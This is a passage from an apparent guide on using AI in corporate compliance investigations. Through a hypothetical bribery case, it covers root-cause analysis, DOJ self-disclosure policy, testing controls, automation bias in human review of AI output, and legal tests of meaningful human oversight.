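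If the equipment maker gives a language model the case file and asks for a root-cause analysis, it might get the explanation that finance staff paid commissions that did not match the contract because no procedure required them to compare commissions with sales. The recommended remedy would be to add that comparison. This may all be correct, and managers are likely to accept it because the problem is cheap to fix and the explanation embarrasses nobody senior.

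The missing procedure explains how the sales head got the payments through, but not why he wanted to. Suppose headquarters had demanded 25% growth in a regional market growing by 4%, half his pay depended on reaching that target, and his predecessor had lost the job after missing a similar one. Even with the new comparison in place, he might pay the next bribe through an inflated training contract.

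An AI analysis tends to stop at the procedural gap, partly because companies document their procedures in detail, while a chief executive may apply pressure in a phone call. The wording of the request also matters, since a model asked to "identify the control failure" will look for a control. If asked, a current model will readily suggest sales pressure as a possible cause, but it would do so for almost any sales scandal. To find out whether pressure mattered here, an investigator has to ask the sales staff, preferably without their managers present.

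From 2018 to 2022, the Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment, sold equipment to MMZA, a missile manufacturer under US sanctions. According to National Law Review's *Sanctions Due Diligence Failures Lead to OFAC Settlement*, Extreme's compliance team screened nine purchase orders that named a different customer, although seven contained MMZA's email addresses or delivery address. The failure to match those addresses would be a poor explanation for the sales, but an analyst could stop there and recommend software that compares addresses.

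The subsidiary's staff were hiding the customer on purpose, and even told MMZA's employees to register for support under the other company's name. When the compliance team questioned MMZA's military links in 2020, the distributor substituted the other company's website and called the earlier references a mistake. The team accepted this and approved the orders. Better matching would have produced more warnings for a team that had already accepted a weak explanation. Extreme later required compliance staff to record their reasons for lifting a hold, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

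A company can get more from AI by asking it for several competing explanations for the misconduct and the evidence that would count for or against each. Investigators then collect that evidence. Before accepting a cause, they should ask whether the proposed remedy would have stopped someone who knew about it and still wanted to pay the bribe. An executive who set the sales targets should not have the final say on whether those targets caused the misconduct.

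The repair also involves choices. AI could test a new rule on three years of past commissions and find that it would have stopped all six improper payments, but also 300 proper ones. A finance manager can decide whether 300 is too many. Executives should decide whether to change the region's growth target or the sales head's bonus plan, together with the board if the chief executive set them.

### Compensating those harmed

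The hospitals may have paid inflated prices to cover the bribes. AI can compare these prices with prices elsewhere and might find, for instance, that ventilators cost $22,000 through the distributor and $20,000 from the company directly. Part of the $2,000 difference may have paid for shipping and local repairs, so someone has to decide what a fair price would have been. Someone also has to check who will receive the refund, because the software might send it to the hospital's usual contact, who may have taken the bribe.

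Automation is safer for paying money out than for recovering it. If the company refunds a hospital too much, the company bears the loss, whereas a demand for money that isn't owed harms a person who may lack the records or the means to object.

Australia's government made this mistake on a very large scale between 2015 and 2019 in Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment. People had to disprove such figures, often with payslips several years old.

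When he approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Almost nine in ten had paid something, so a company should not take payment as a sign that its demand was correct.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. A better model would not have helped if officials had still treated average income as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The scheme also removed much of the checking that staff had previously done.

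The equipment maker could repeat the error when it tries to recover bonuses. Suppose 14 salespeople shared a bonus based on the region's total sales, and software deducts an equal share of the tainted part from each person's wages. Some of them may never have dealt with the distributor. The company should have evidence about each person before it asks for money, explain how it calculated the sum, and suspend collection while the person disputes it. It also needs a lawyer to check whether it may deduct anything from wages.

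### Discipline

When an analysis attributes misconduct to a missing check, the company tends to punish whoever would have done the checking. At the equipment maker, that is the finance clerk who released the six payments. According to the system log, she approved each one in under a minute, which looks careless. In an interview, she might say that she questioned the second payment by phone and her manager told her the legal department had cleared it. If that is true, she did roughly what the company would want, and the investigators have a new question for her manager.

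An accused employee should learn the specific allegation, see the main evidence and have time to answer before anyone decides on a penalty. Fairness requires this regardless of the law, and legal requirements for automated decisions about employees may add to it.

The Department of Justice expects appropriate discipline for employees who failed in oversight and those with supervisory authority over the area, as well as direct participants in the misconduct. WorldECR (2025) describes the case of Soong, an employee who pleaded guilty to breaking US export rules. Soong's employer disciplined a supervisor who had failed to oversee Soong properly. It also repaid the government for embezzled funds and for the time Soong had spent on crime instead of contracted work. Prosecutors declined to charge the employer, which had reported the matter itself.

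AI is useful for checking that penalties are consistent. The D.C. government tells its supervisors to gather an employee's work history, disciplinary record, and the penalties the agency has imposed for similar conduct. A language model could search hundreds of old files for comparable cases in minutes. Suppose it finds that the equipment maker dismissed 12 of 20 junior employees for falsifying records but only 3 of 20 managers. There may be a good explanation, for example that the junior employees had stolen money and the managers had backdated forms, but someone has to read the 40 files to find out.

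If the company instead asks the model to recommend a penalty based on past practice, the model may well recommend leniency for the sales head because the company has been lenient with managers before. That recommendation would follow precedent but still be unfair to the clerk. The company can use the old cases to find unequal treatment, and then set the penalty for each kind of conduct, regardless of rank.

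### The Justice Department's disclosure policy

Unlike a bank that must file a suspicious activity report, a company that discovers it has paid bribes can often choose whether to tell prosecutors. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice released a single policy on what it offers companies that report themselves. The policy covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust and replaces the separate policies of the department's divisions and local offices.

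The policy's four conditions for avoiding charges are voluntary disclosure, full cooperation, timely remediation and the absence of aggravating circumstances. Aggravating circumstances include serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm and a record of earlier offences. Paul Weiss notes that the 2026 policy counts any criminal resolution in the past five years as part of that record, and older ones if the misconduct was similar. Prosecutors may decline to charge despite aggravating circumstances.

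A disclosure counts as voluntary only if it passes five tests, which National Law Review's *Horseshoes, Hand Grenades, and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* sets out:

- the company reports in good faith to the appropriate part of the department;
- the department does not already know of the misconduct;
- the company had no existing duty to disclose it to the department;
- no disclosure or government investigation is imminent;
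- the company reports reasonably promptly after becoming aware of the misconduct, and can show that it did.

A company that reported in good faith but failed one of these tests (a "near miss", in the department's term) may still get a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors bring no charges as long as the company keeps to the terms. Companies with aggravating circumstances can qualify for the same treatment.

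| Route | Who qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | Companies that meet all four conditions | No charges, but the company gives up its illicit profits and compensates victims |
| Near miss or aggravating circumstances | Companies that cooperated and remediated fully but cannot get a declination | Usually a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, no outside monitor, and 50% to 75% off the fine |
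| Other cases | Everyone else | Prosecutors choose the outcome, with at most 50% off the fine |

The reduction on the second route applies to the low end of the fine range in the federal sentencing guidelines. If the low end were $20 million, the equipment maker would pay a fine of between $5 million and $10 million, plus any profits it gave up. Because the reduction is no longer fixed at 75%, as it was under the 2025 policy, the quality of a company's remediation may now affect the size of its fine.

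Where the company sends its report also matters. According to National Law Review's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026), a report made only to a regulator generally does not qualify, although prosecutors may accept one in some circumstances. If a whistleblower has reported to both the company and the Justice Department, the company can still qualify by reporting as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal report.

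AI can help a company cooperate with prosecutors, but they want facts attributed to specific sources, not a general narrative. Each entry in an AI-written chronology therefore needs a link to the document or witness that supports it.

AI can also estimate the cost of each choice. Suppose reporting would cost the equipment maker $15 million in surrendered profits, compensation and legal fees, while discovery by prosecutors would cost $60 million. On those figures alone, reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above 25%. Nobody knows that chance precisely, because it depends on what the distributor, the clerk and the hospital officials do next. The calculation also omits whether the board is willing to leave a crime unreported to save money. If directors stay silent because the estimate was 20%, they may later have to explain that decision to a prosecutor.

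### Directive 26-12

On October 1, the head of the department's National Fraud Enforcement Division issued Directive 26-12, telling the division's prosecutors to follow the policy and setting their priorities. National Law Review lists four priority areas: health care, government contracts, evasion of government revenue, and imports and forced labour. Prosecutors must report corporate investigations to a central Corporate Enforcement Section, which will also lead the checks on whether companies keep to their agreements.

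The directive tells prosecutors to give "great weight" to certain facts when they decide whether to bring charges. Some have numerical thresholds, such as misconduct that lasted at least three years, affected three or more federal court districts, harmed at least 25 victims or caused $25 million in losses. Others require judgement, including management's involvement and concealment from auditors.

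If the division took up the distributor case, software that checked only the duration of the payments (18 months) and their total ($1.2 million) could report a favorable result. It would miss that a regional head of sales knew about the payments, and that the company's auditors relied on accounts that described the bribes as commissions. The list is also not exhaustive, so a company cannot conclude that a matter is minor just because no item on the list applies.

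The directive also calls for programmes that reward whistleblowers, including people who took part in the crime. This makes waiting riskier, because the distributor's bookkeeper might report the bribes while the equipment maker is still refining its root-cause analysis.

### One disclosure, two assessments

Extreme Networks received a whistleblower's complaint about its Russian sales in April 2022 and investigated with outside lawyers. It reopened the inquiry after further allegations. In October, a journalist asked for comment on a forthcoming article and cited facts the company's lawyers had not known. Extreme reported the matter to the Justice Department days before the article appeared.

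On October 27, 2026, the department and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, announced separate resolutions of the case.

| | Justice Department | OFAC |
|---|---|---|
| Did the report count as voluntary self-disclosure? | No | Yes |
| How serious was the conduct? | No aggravating circumstances | Egregious |
| Effect of the company's response | Non-prosecution agreement and half off the fine | Half off the base penalty, and credit for remediation |
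| Amount | $487,861 fine and $487,861 in forfeited proceeds | $1,529,685, less credit for the criminal fine |
| Did Extreme admit wrongdoing? | Yes | No |

Extreme owed about $2 million in total. Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Announces First ‘Near Miss’ Non-Prosecution Agreement Under Its Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) puts the figure at roughly $2.5 million because it counts the criminal fine twice.

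The Justice Department considered the disclosure too late because the article was about to appear, but gave Extreme credit for its earlier investigation, its cooperation and its remediation. Extreme had produced nearly 400,000 documents, closed the Russian subsidiary and dropped the distributor, according to National Law Review's *The DOJ's First "Near-Miss" Resolution*. OFAC did accept the disclosure as voluntary, but found that Extreme had shown reckless disregard for sanctions.

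The agencies' rules largely explain the difference over timing. OFAC's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), depends on whether a government agency has already discovered the violation, so discovery by a journalist does not count. The Justice Department's policy also rules out a report made when public disclosure by anyone is imminent.

A language model could find that difference by reading the two rules, but a single automated verdict of "qualifies" or "does not qualify" would be wrong for one agency or the other. Diaz Trade Law's *DOJ’s First “Near-Miss” NPA* (2026) advises companies to assess their criminal exposure before they report to any agency. An AI agent that filed with OFAC as soon as OFAC's test was met could alert the government before the company had reported to prosecutors.

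Timing is harder to automate. Extreme missed out on a declination because of a journalist's inquiry, and nothing in the company's own files would have shown when it was coming. Software that waited for the investigation to reach a set level of confidence might have waited too long, just as the people did. The Department of Justice encourages companies to report even before they finish investigating. OFAC likewise accepts an initial notice and generally expects the detailed report within 180 days.

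A model also has too few outcomes to learn from. Extreme's agreement, the first near-miss agreement under the policy, runs for three years, although the policy provides for fewer than three. The Department of Justice has also granted full declinations, including one to the German engineering company Bosch, according to its *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. A model can explain the policy, but it would be unwise to trust its estimate of how prosecutors will apply the policy to a new case.

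At the equipment maker, AI should therefore prepare a separate analysis for each authority and update it when something changes, such as a reporter's call or a new whistleblower complaint. The board should discuss disclosure as soon as the evidence of bribery is credible, and set a date for its decision. If executives are under suspicion, directors with no connection to the payments should make that decision.

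### Testing the repair

Before closing the case, the company needs evidence that the new control works. It could submit 60 test invoices with commissions that do not match sales. If the control stops all 60, the company can be 95% confident that the control misses fewer than about 5% of invoices like these. AI can write realistic variations, such as a commission split into small amounts or relabelled as a training fee. Someone who knows the region should add the tricks that a dishonest manager would try. If a test invoice gets through, the company must be able to cancel it before money leaves its account.

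The log should record what stopped each attempt. The online broker TradeStation had a tool that imitated customers trying to log in from sanctioned places. Willkie (2026) reports that the company stopped using the tool in 2021 because it thought the tool was ineffective. It later discovered that its internet and cloud providers had been blocking the test attempts before they reached its systems, so TradeStation's own controls had never been tested. Without an effective test, the company allowed 481 prohibited trades in less than a year. It settled with OFAC for $1,110,661, according to Lewis Brisbois' *OFAC Settles Violations of Sanctions Involving Prohibited Securities Trading*.

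To find out whether the pressure on the sales team has eased, the company has to check whether executives changed the growth target and ask staff whether they now feel able to refuse a doubtful payment, because invoice tests cannot show this.

### How long a quiet period has to be

The six payments were made over 18 months, about one every 90 days. Suppose the company introduces its new control and, after 60 days without another improper payment, an AI tool proposes closing the case because the problem has not recurred.

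If improper payments happen at random at an average rate of one every 90 days, the chance of seeing none in *t* days is e^(−*t*/90). Even if the repair had achieved nothing, the company would therefore have about a 51% chance of seeing none in 60 days.

| Quiet period | Chance if nothing had changed | Chance if the repair had only halved the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 51% | 72% |
| 90 days | 37% | 61% |
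| 180 days | 14% | 37% |
| 270 days | 5% | 22% |
| 540 days | 0.2% | 5% |

The quiet period becomes informative at around 270 days, because a run that long would have only a 5% chance of occurring if nothing had changed. It takes about 540 days to rule out a repair that only halved the problem.

These figures assume that the company would notice every improper payment. If its monitoring finds only two-thirds of them, 270 days becomes 405. The payments may not be randomly timed either. If the sales head paid a bribe at the end of each quarter, 60 quiet days after the last one would be no evidence that the bribery had stopped, while a quiet quarter-end would be fairly strong evidence. If the company has stopped paying the distributor altogether, the absence of improper payments to it is no evidence either. The company should count quiet days only for payments that someone could still misuse,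 such as those to other distributors in the region.

The company can tell the clerk the outcome of her case as soon as it has decided, and end the inquiry into past payments when the investigators finish, without waiting nine months. The repair should stay open as a separate item, with a named owner and a review date at least 270 days after the control began. At that review, someone who did not design the repair should examine the test results, the quiet period and any unpaid compensation before agreeing to close it. If another improper payment appears earlier, the software should reopen the root-cause analysis and alert the reviewer the same day.

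## Checking that human review works

The equipment maker tested its new payment control with 60 false invoices before it closed the distributor case. It can test its reviewers similarly, because even daily review may catch very few errors. The consultancy ACA Group (2026), in *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI*, reports a survey of 261 people, most of them in financial compliance. In 60% of their firms, people reviewed AI output continuously, but only 38% of firms had a formal programme for testing that output.

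An article on the legal site Mondaq distinguishes between the promise of human review, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that it worked. The equipment maker might promise in its policy that an analyst approves every closure, while the software lets her approve 50 with one click.

### How review becomes a formality

The number of alerts limits how carefully anyone can read them. In the earlier example, the higher threshold flags 2,176 payments a quarter and the lower one flags 6,182. The table assumes 62 working days, each with seven hours of uninterrupted review.

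| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per working day | 35 | 100 |
| Minutes per flag for one analyst | 12 | 4 |
| Analysts needed at 20 minutes per flag | 2 | 5 |

In four minutes, an analyst could read the software's summary but probably not the contract. Analysts might then find fewer breaches with the lower threshold than with the higher one. The lower threshold flags 194 breaches instead of 180, but if hurried analysts recognise 85% of those flagged and analysts with more time recognise 95%, they find 165 and 171 respectively.

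Pressure also makes automation bias more likely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person accepts wrong advice, such as a proposal to close an alert about a bribe. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

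Experience can reinforce the habit. About 92% of the alerts at the higher threshold concern proper payments, so an analyst who cleared every alert without reading it would be right about 11 times out of 12.

Some reviewers see only a score and a summary, never the evidence. They can judge whether the summary makes sense, but not whether it is true or complete.

A company can also penalise disagreement without meaning to. Suppose the analyst can accept a closure with one click, but has to fill in a form and ask her manager before rejecting it. A target of 35 alerts a day then gives her a good reason to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

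Over time, reviewers may lose the skills they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. Before the introduction, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. An analyst who has spent two years approving AI-written conclusions may likewise struggle to investigate a distributor from scratch.

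### Experiments on people working with AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

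In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a compliance reviewer does. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One team found both patterns using the same experimental design on different tasks.

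| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Without the AI, the people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they were poorly placed to correct the AI's mistakes.

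Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The advantage of people with AI over people alone was similar (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and in these the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

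AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors, but the pattern closely matches the earlier one. Stronger models could make the problem worse, since they will outperform reviewers on more tasks.

Experiments on particular groups give a better idea of how often reviewers abandon a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a right answer in 38. The reported automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not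 make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with members of the public. When an AI system gave wrong advice on an easy identification task, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

Expertise and a stake in the answer seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. A compliance analyst has the expertise, but a daily target also gives her a reason to hurry. Reviewers can also make the opposite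 mistake, as the junior lawyers in the opioid study did when they rejected about a third of the relevant documents. The equipment maker therefore needs figures for its own reviewers.

### A survey linking unchecked AI output to fines

Enhesa, which sells regulatory information, surveyed 273 senior staff in compliance, risk, legal, safety and sustainability at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees. According to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), 40% of teams often or always act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Of the teams that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of other teams. The survey came out in October, and *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) repeated the comparison in November.

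EHS Today's headline claims more than these figures support. They cover whether a team reported a fine, not the size of the fine, and they do not show that skipping the checks caused it. A badly run team might skip checks and also break more rules. A company in a heavily regulated industry might receive more fines and have less time for checking. A fine could also prompt a team to start checking, which would make any real effect look smaller.

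The group that never checks may be small, too. If it had 27 teams, 37% would be ten teams, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%. Enhesa also has an interest in the result, because it sells an alternative to relying on general AI models. Checking quite plausibly prevents some fines, but the survey only compares teams that check with teams that don't, so it cannot show which checks work.

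### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies. He concluded that most research gives little reason to expect people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases reliably. He argues that requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed algorithms and reduces the accountability of the vendors and policymakers behind them.

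The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose the equipment maker learns that a product wrongly closes one serious alert in 20, but buys it because an analyst will approve every closure. If she has four minutes for each alert, most of those errors may still get through while the company believes it has dealt with the problem. The analyst may also get the blame when an error is found. Green would shift the burden of proof to the organisation, which would have to justify using the algorithm and show that its proposed oversight works before adopting either.

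There are good replies to parts of this argument. People do improve on AI at some tasks, as the bird pictures show, and experts doing familiar work seem to resist bad advice better than the average participant. Reviewers can also serve purposes other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, including slowing a process down and protecting the dignity of the people it affects. An employee facing dismissal, for example, benefits from a hearing with a manager even if the manager is no more accurate than the software.

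Neither reply helps a company that has a reviewer only to catch errors, and such a company should have to show that she catches them.

### Legal tests of meaningful involvement

European law already distinguishes real human review from token review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include explicit consent, but a person who consents can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

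A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. The article protects individuals, so the equipment maker's European employees could rely on it, but the distributor, as a company, could not.

The EU's Court of Justice broadened the rule in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the agency argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The equipment maker could face the same problem with software that scores employees for likely misconduct. If managers dismiss nearly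 everyone who scores above 0.9, Article 22 may still apply to the scoring, even though a manager signs each dismissal.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its risk team had investigated the software's warnings and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown it to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and the drivers had not had a chance to speak to them. In related rulings the same day, the court ordered Uber and its rival Ola to tell drivers more about their automated decisions.

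A second signature is therefore weak evidence if the company cannot show what either person examined. A court may well apply similar reasoning to the "meaningful human intervention" that Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will require.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires companies that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

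These duties do not apply yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The act will cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

Annex III covers employee monitoring, performance evaluation and termination decisions, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It probably does not cover software that scores payments to distributors, but it could if the company used the scores to evaluate the staff who approved the payments. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

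These tests focus on what reviewers know, see and have the power to change, but a reviewer could pass all of them and still miss most errors.

### Controls and their costs

The equipment maker can combine several controls. The costs below assume the higher threshold and 20 minutes for a careful review.

| Control | How the equipment maker could use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The analyst records her decision before the software shows its proposal | She loses much of the time AI would have saved |
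| Access to sources | Each statement in the summary links to an invoice, contract or email | More people can open confidential files |
| Planted errors | The queue includes cases with known answers | Review time, and someone to manage the cases |
| Second review | Another analyst re-examines a random 5% of decisions, or 109 a quarter | About 36 hours a quarter |
| Time limits | Each analyst handles at most 21 alerts a day | More analysts, or fewer alerts |
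| Tracked overrides | The software records each rejection, the reason and the outcome | Writing time, and records that an opponent may obtain |

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it. They may still change their minds after seeing it, but the company can count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Deciding first is slow, so the equipment maker might require it only for every alert about a possible payment to an official and for a random tenth of other alerts.

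Access to sources works best when checking is quick. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the commission clause in the distributor's contract lets the analyst check a figure in seconds, while three paragraphs of reasoning may only make a wrong figure more convincing.

Checking can take more time than managers realise. Paligo, which sells software for managing the content that AI uses, surveyed 411 business leaders for *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026). Of the 334 whose organisations had encountered AI errors, 51% said a typical error took at least five staff hours to investigate, verify and correct. Only 27% of all respondents said their organisation measured the time it spent on verification.

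An analyst doing a second review should not see the AI's proposal or the first analyst's decision, because she may simply agree with them. Two analysts with the same training can still miss the same problems, so an investigator from another team should occasionally review the sample.

A daily limit on alerts per analyst is more useful than a minimum time for each alert, because an analyst can leave an alert open while she does something else. The limit will create a backlog unless the company hires more analysts or reduces the number of alerts. Very quick approvals are still worth investigating, because an analyst who closes 40 alerts in ten minutes has not read the contracts.

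Ethisphere, which studies corporate ethics programmes, advises companies to log human review, sample it and report on it. But a detailed log can create legal risk. Hunton's *CIPL Publishes Report on How AI-Powered Tools Can Improve Compliance Outcomes* (2026) mentions the tension between detailed audit trails and legal privilege. So when the analyst rejects a closure, she should record the facts she relied on and leave legal conclusions to the lawyers.

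### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted error is a case with a known wrong answer that looks like ordinary work. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The equipment maker could take an old alert that led to a real investigation, change the names and have the software propose closing it. In other cases, the summary could leave out the most important email, or cite a real invoice that does not support its claim. The company needs tests like these because an analyst who catches false statements may still miss omissions.

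If the analyst catches all 300 planted errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on her miss rate is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%, by the rule used earlier for samples. With a true miss rate of 1%, she would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300. If she misses 15, her estimated miss rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%.

The 1% figure applies to one analyst. If ten analysts each catch 30 planted errors, the company has good evidence about the team's average, but any one of them could still miss almost 10% of errors.

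At 12 minutes each, 300 planted errors take 60 hours, or about 14% of one analyst's quarter. Spreading them over a year reduces this to 15 hours a quarter, but the company waits longer for the results.

Even a perfect score can overstate how well the analyst normally works. The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and they make errors more common, which can make her more attentive. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. The participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. With 300 planted errors in a quarter's alerts, about one case in eight is a test, while serious misconduct is much rarer.

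Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases and withdraw each one as soon as the analyst decides on it. Otherwise a fictitious bribe might reach the audit committee or the company's bank. Analysts should know that the company runs these tests, but not which cases are tests.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Overrides are easier to count than errors, so managers may treat the override rate as a measure of how well review works. Suppose the software proposes to close 1,000 alerts and the analyst rejects ten, an override rate of 1%. At least three different situations could produce that rate.

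| Situation | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals rejected | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful analyst | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive analyst | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Accurate software, analyst who rejects the wrong ones | 10 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, the analyst misses all ten errors and adds ten of her own by rejecting correct proposals. A second analyst can help tell the situations apart by reviewing a random sample of 200 of the 990 accepted proposals. She would expect to find no errors in the first situation, about 18 in the second and about two in the third. She should also examine all ten rejections, because in the third situation every one of them was wrong.

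A high override rate doesn't prove that human review works either. Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026) describes a survey of 5,000 employees who use AI or automation at work, some of whom overrode AI output because the process around it was badly set up. At the equipment maker, analysts might reject hundreds of correct closures because the software gives them no way to ask for a missing invoice.

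Changes in the override rate can be more informative. If overrides fall from 5% to 1% in the month after a manager raises the daily target, and neither the software nor the mix of alerts has changed, the analysts have probably started reading less.

If an analyst misses 60 of 300 planted errors, the company should find out why before it blames or replaces her. If most of the misses come late in the day, she probably has too many alerts. If the missed errors involve omitted emails, she may not have access to the mailbox. If her notes show that she noticed the errors but approved the closures anyway, the cause is more likely to be the target or the rejection form than her judgement.

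If she still misses a fifth of the errors after the company has fixed these problems, the company should stop treating her approval as a safeguard. It could use the software only for alerts where a wrong closure does little harm, and have her do work the software cannot do, such as calling hospitals to ask what the distributor did for them. Where the law requires a person's approval, she would still give it, but the company should plan on her missing about one error in five.

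## Who is accountable when an AI-assisted decision is wrong

Suppose the equipment maker's software had proposed closing the first alert about the distributor as an ordinary commission, the analyst had agreed, and the bribes had continued for another year. Several people and organisations might then have to answer for the mistake, each on different grounds.

| Who | Usual basis of responsibility | What reliance on AI changes |
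|---|---|---|
| The company | Its employees' acts and its own legal duties | Very little, since it chose the software |
| Directors and executives | Oversight, and what they personally knew | They need to know what the software decides |
| Chief compliance officer | The design and running of the compliance programme | The design includes what the software passes on, and to whom |
| Lawyers | Professional rules and duties to courts | They have to check AI output before relying on it |
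| Reviewer | Her job, and occasionally the law | She may get the blame for errors she had no time to find |
| Vendor | The contract, and some laws that apply to it directly | It controls much of the system but usually promises little |

### The company

Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors do not charge every company they could. According to National Law Review's *Justice Department Issues Memorandum Outlining Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*, they have particularly pursued companies where the fraud was "serious and pervasive" and the company's policies, controls or past misconduct suggested that it had caused or encouraged the offence.

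Most such crimes require a person who knew or intended something, and software is not a person. In November, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices US wholesale power and gas markets, rejected reliance on AI as a defence to market manipulation or as a way around the need to prove intent, as Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) explains. FERC will look for intent in how people trained and monitored the system. If traders saw their AI profit from a manipulative pattern every week and left it running, they would struggle to argue that the manipulation was accidental.

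Many civil rules don't require intent. OFAC can penalise a company for breaching US sanctions even if nobody there was at fault. If the equipment maker pays a listed supplier that a language model wrongly cleared, the equipment maker is liable, although good controls should reduce the penalty.

Companies have also failed to shift blame onto the software. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. When he brought a claim, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

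### The human baseline in the 2024 guidance

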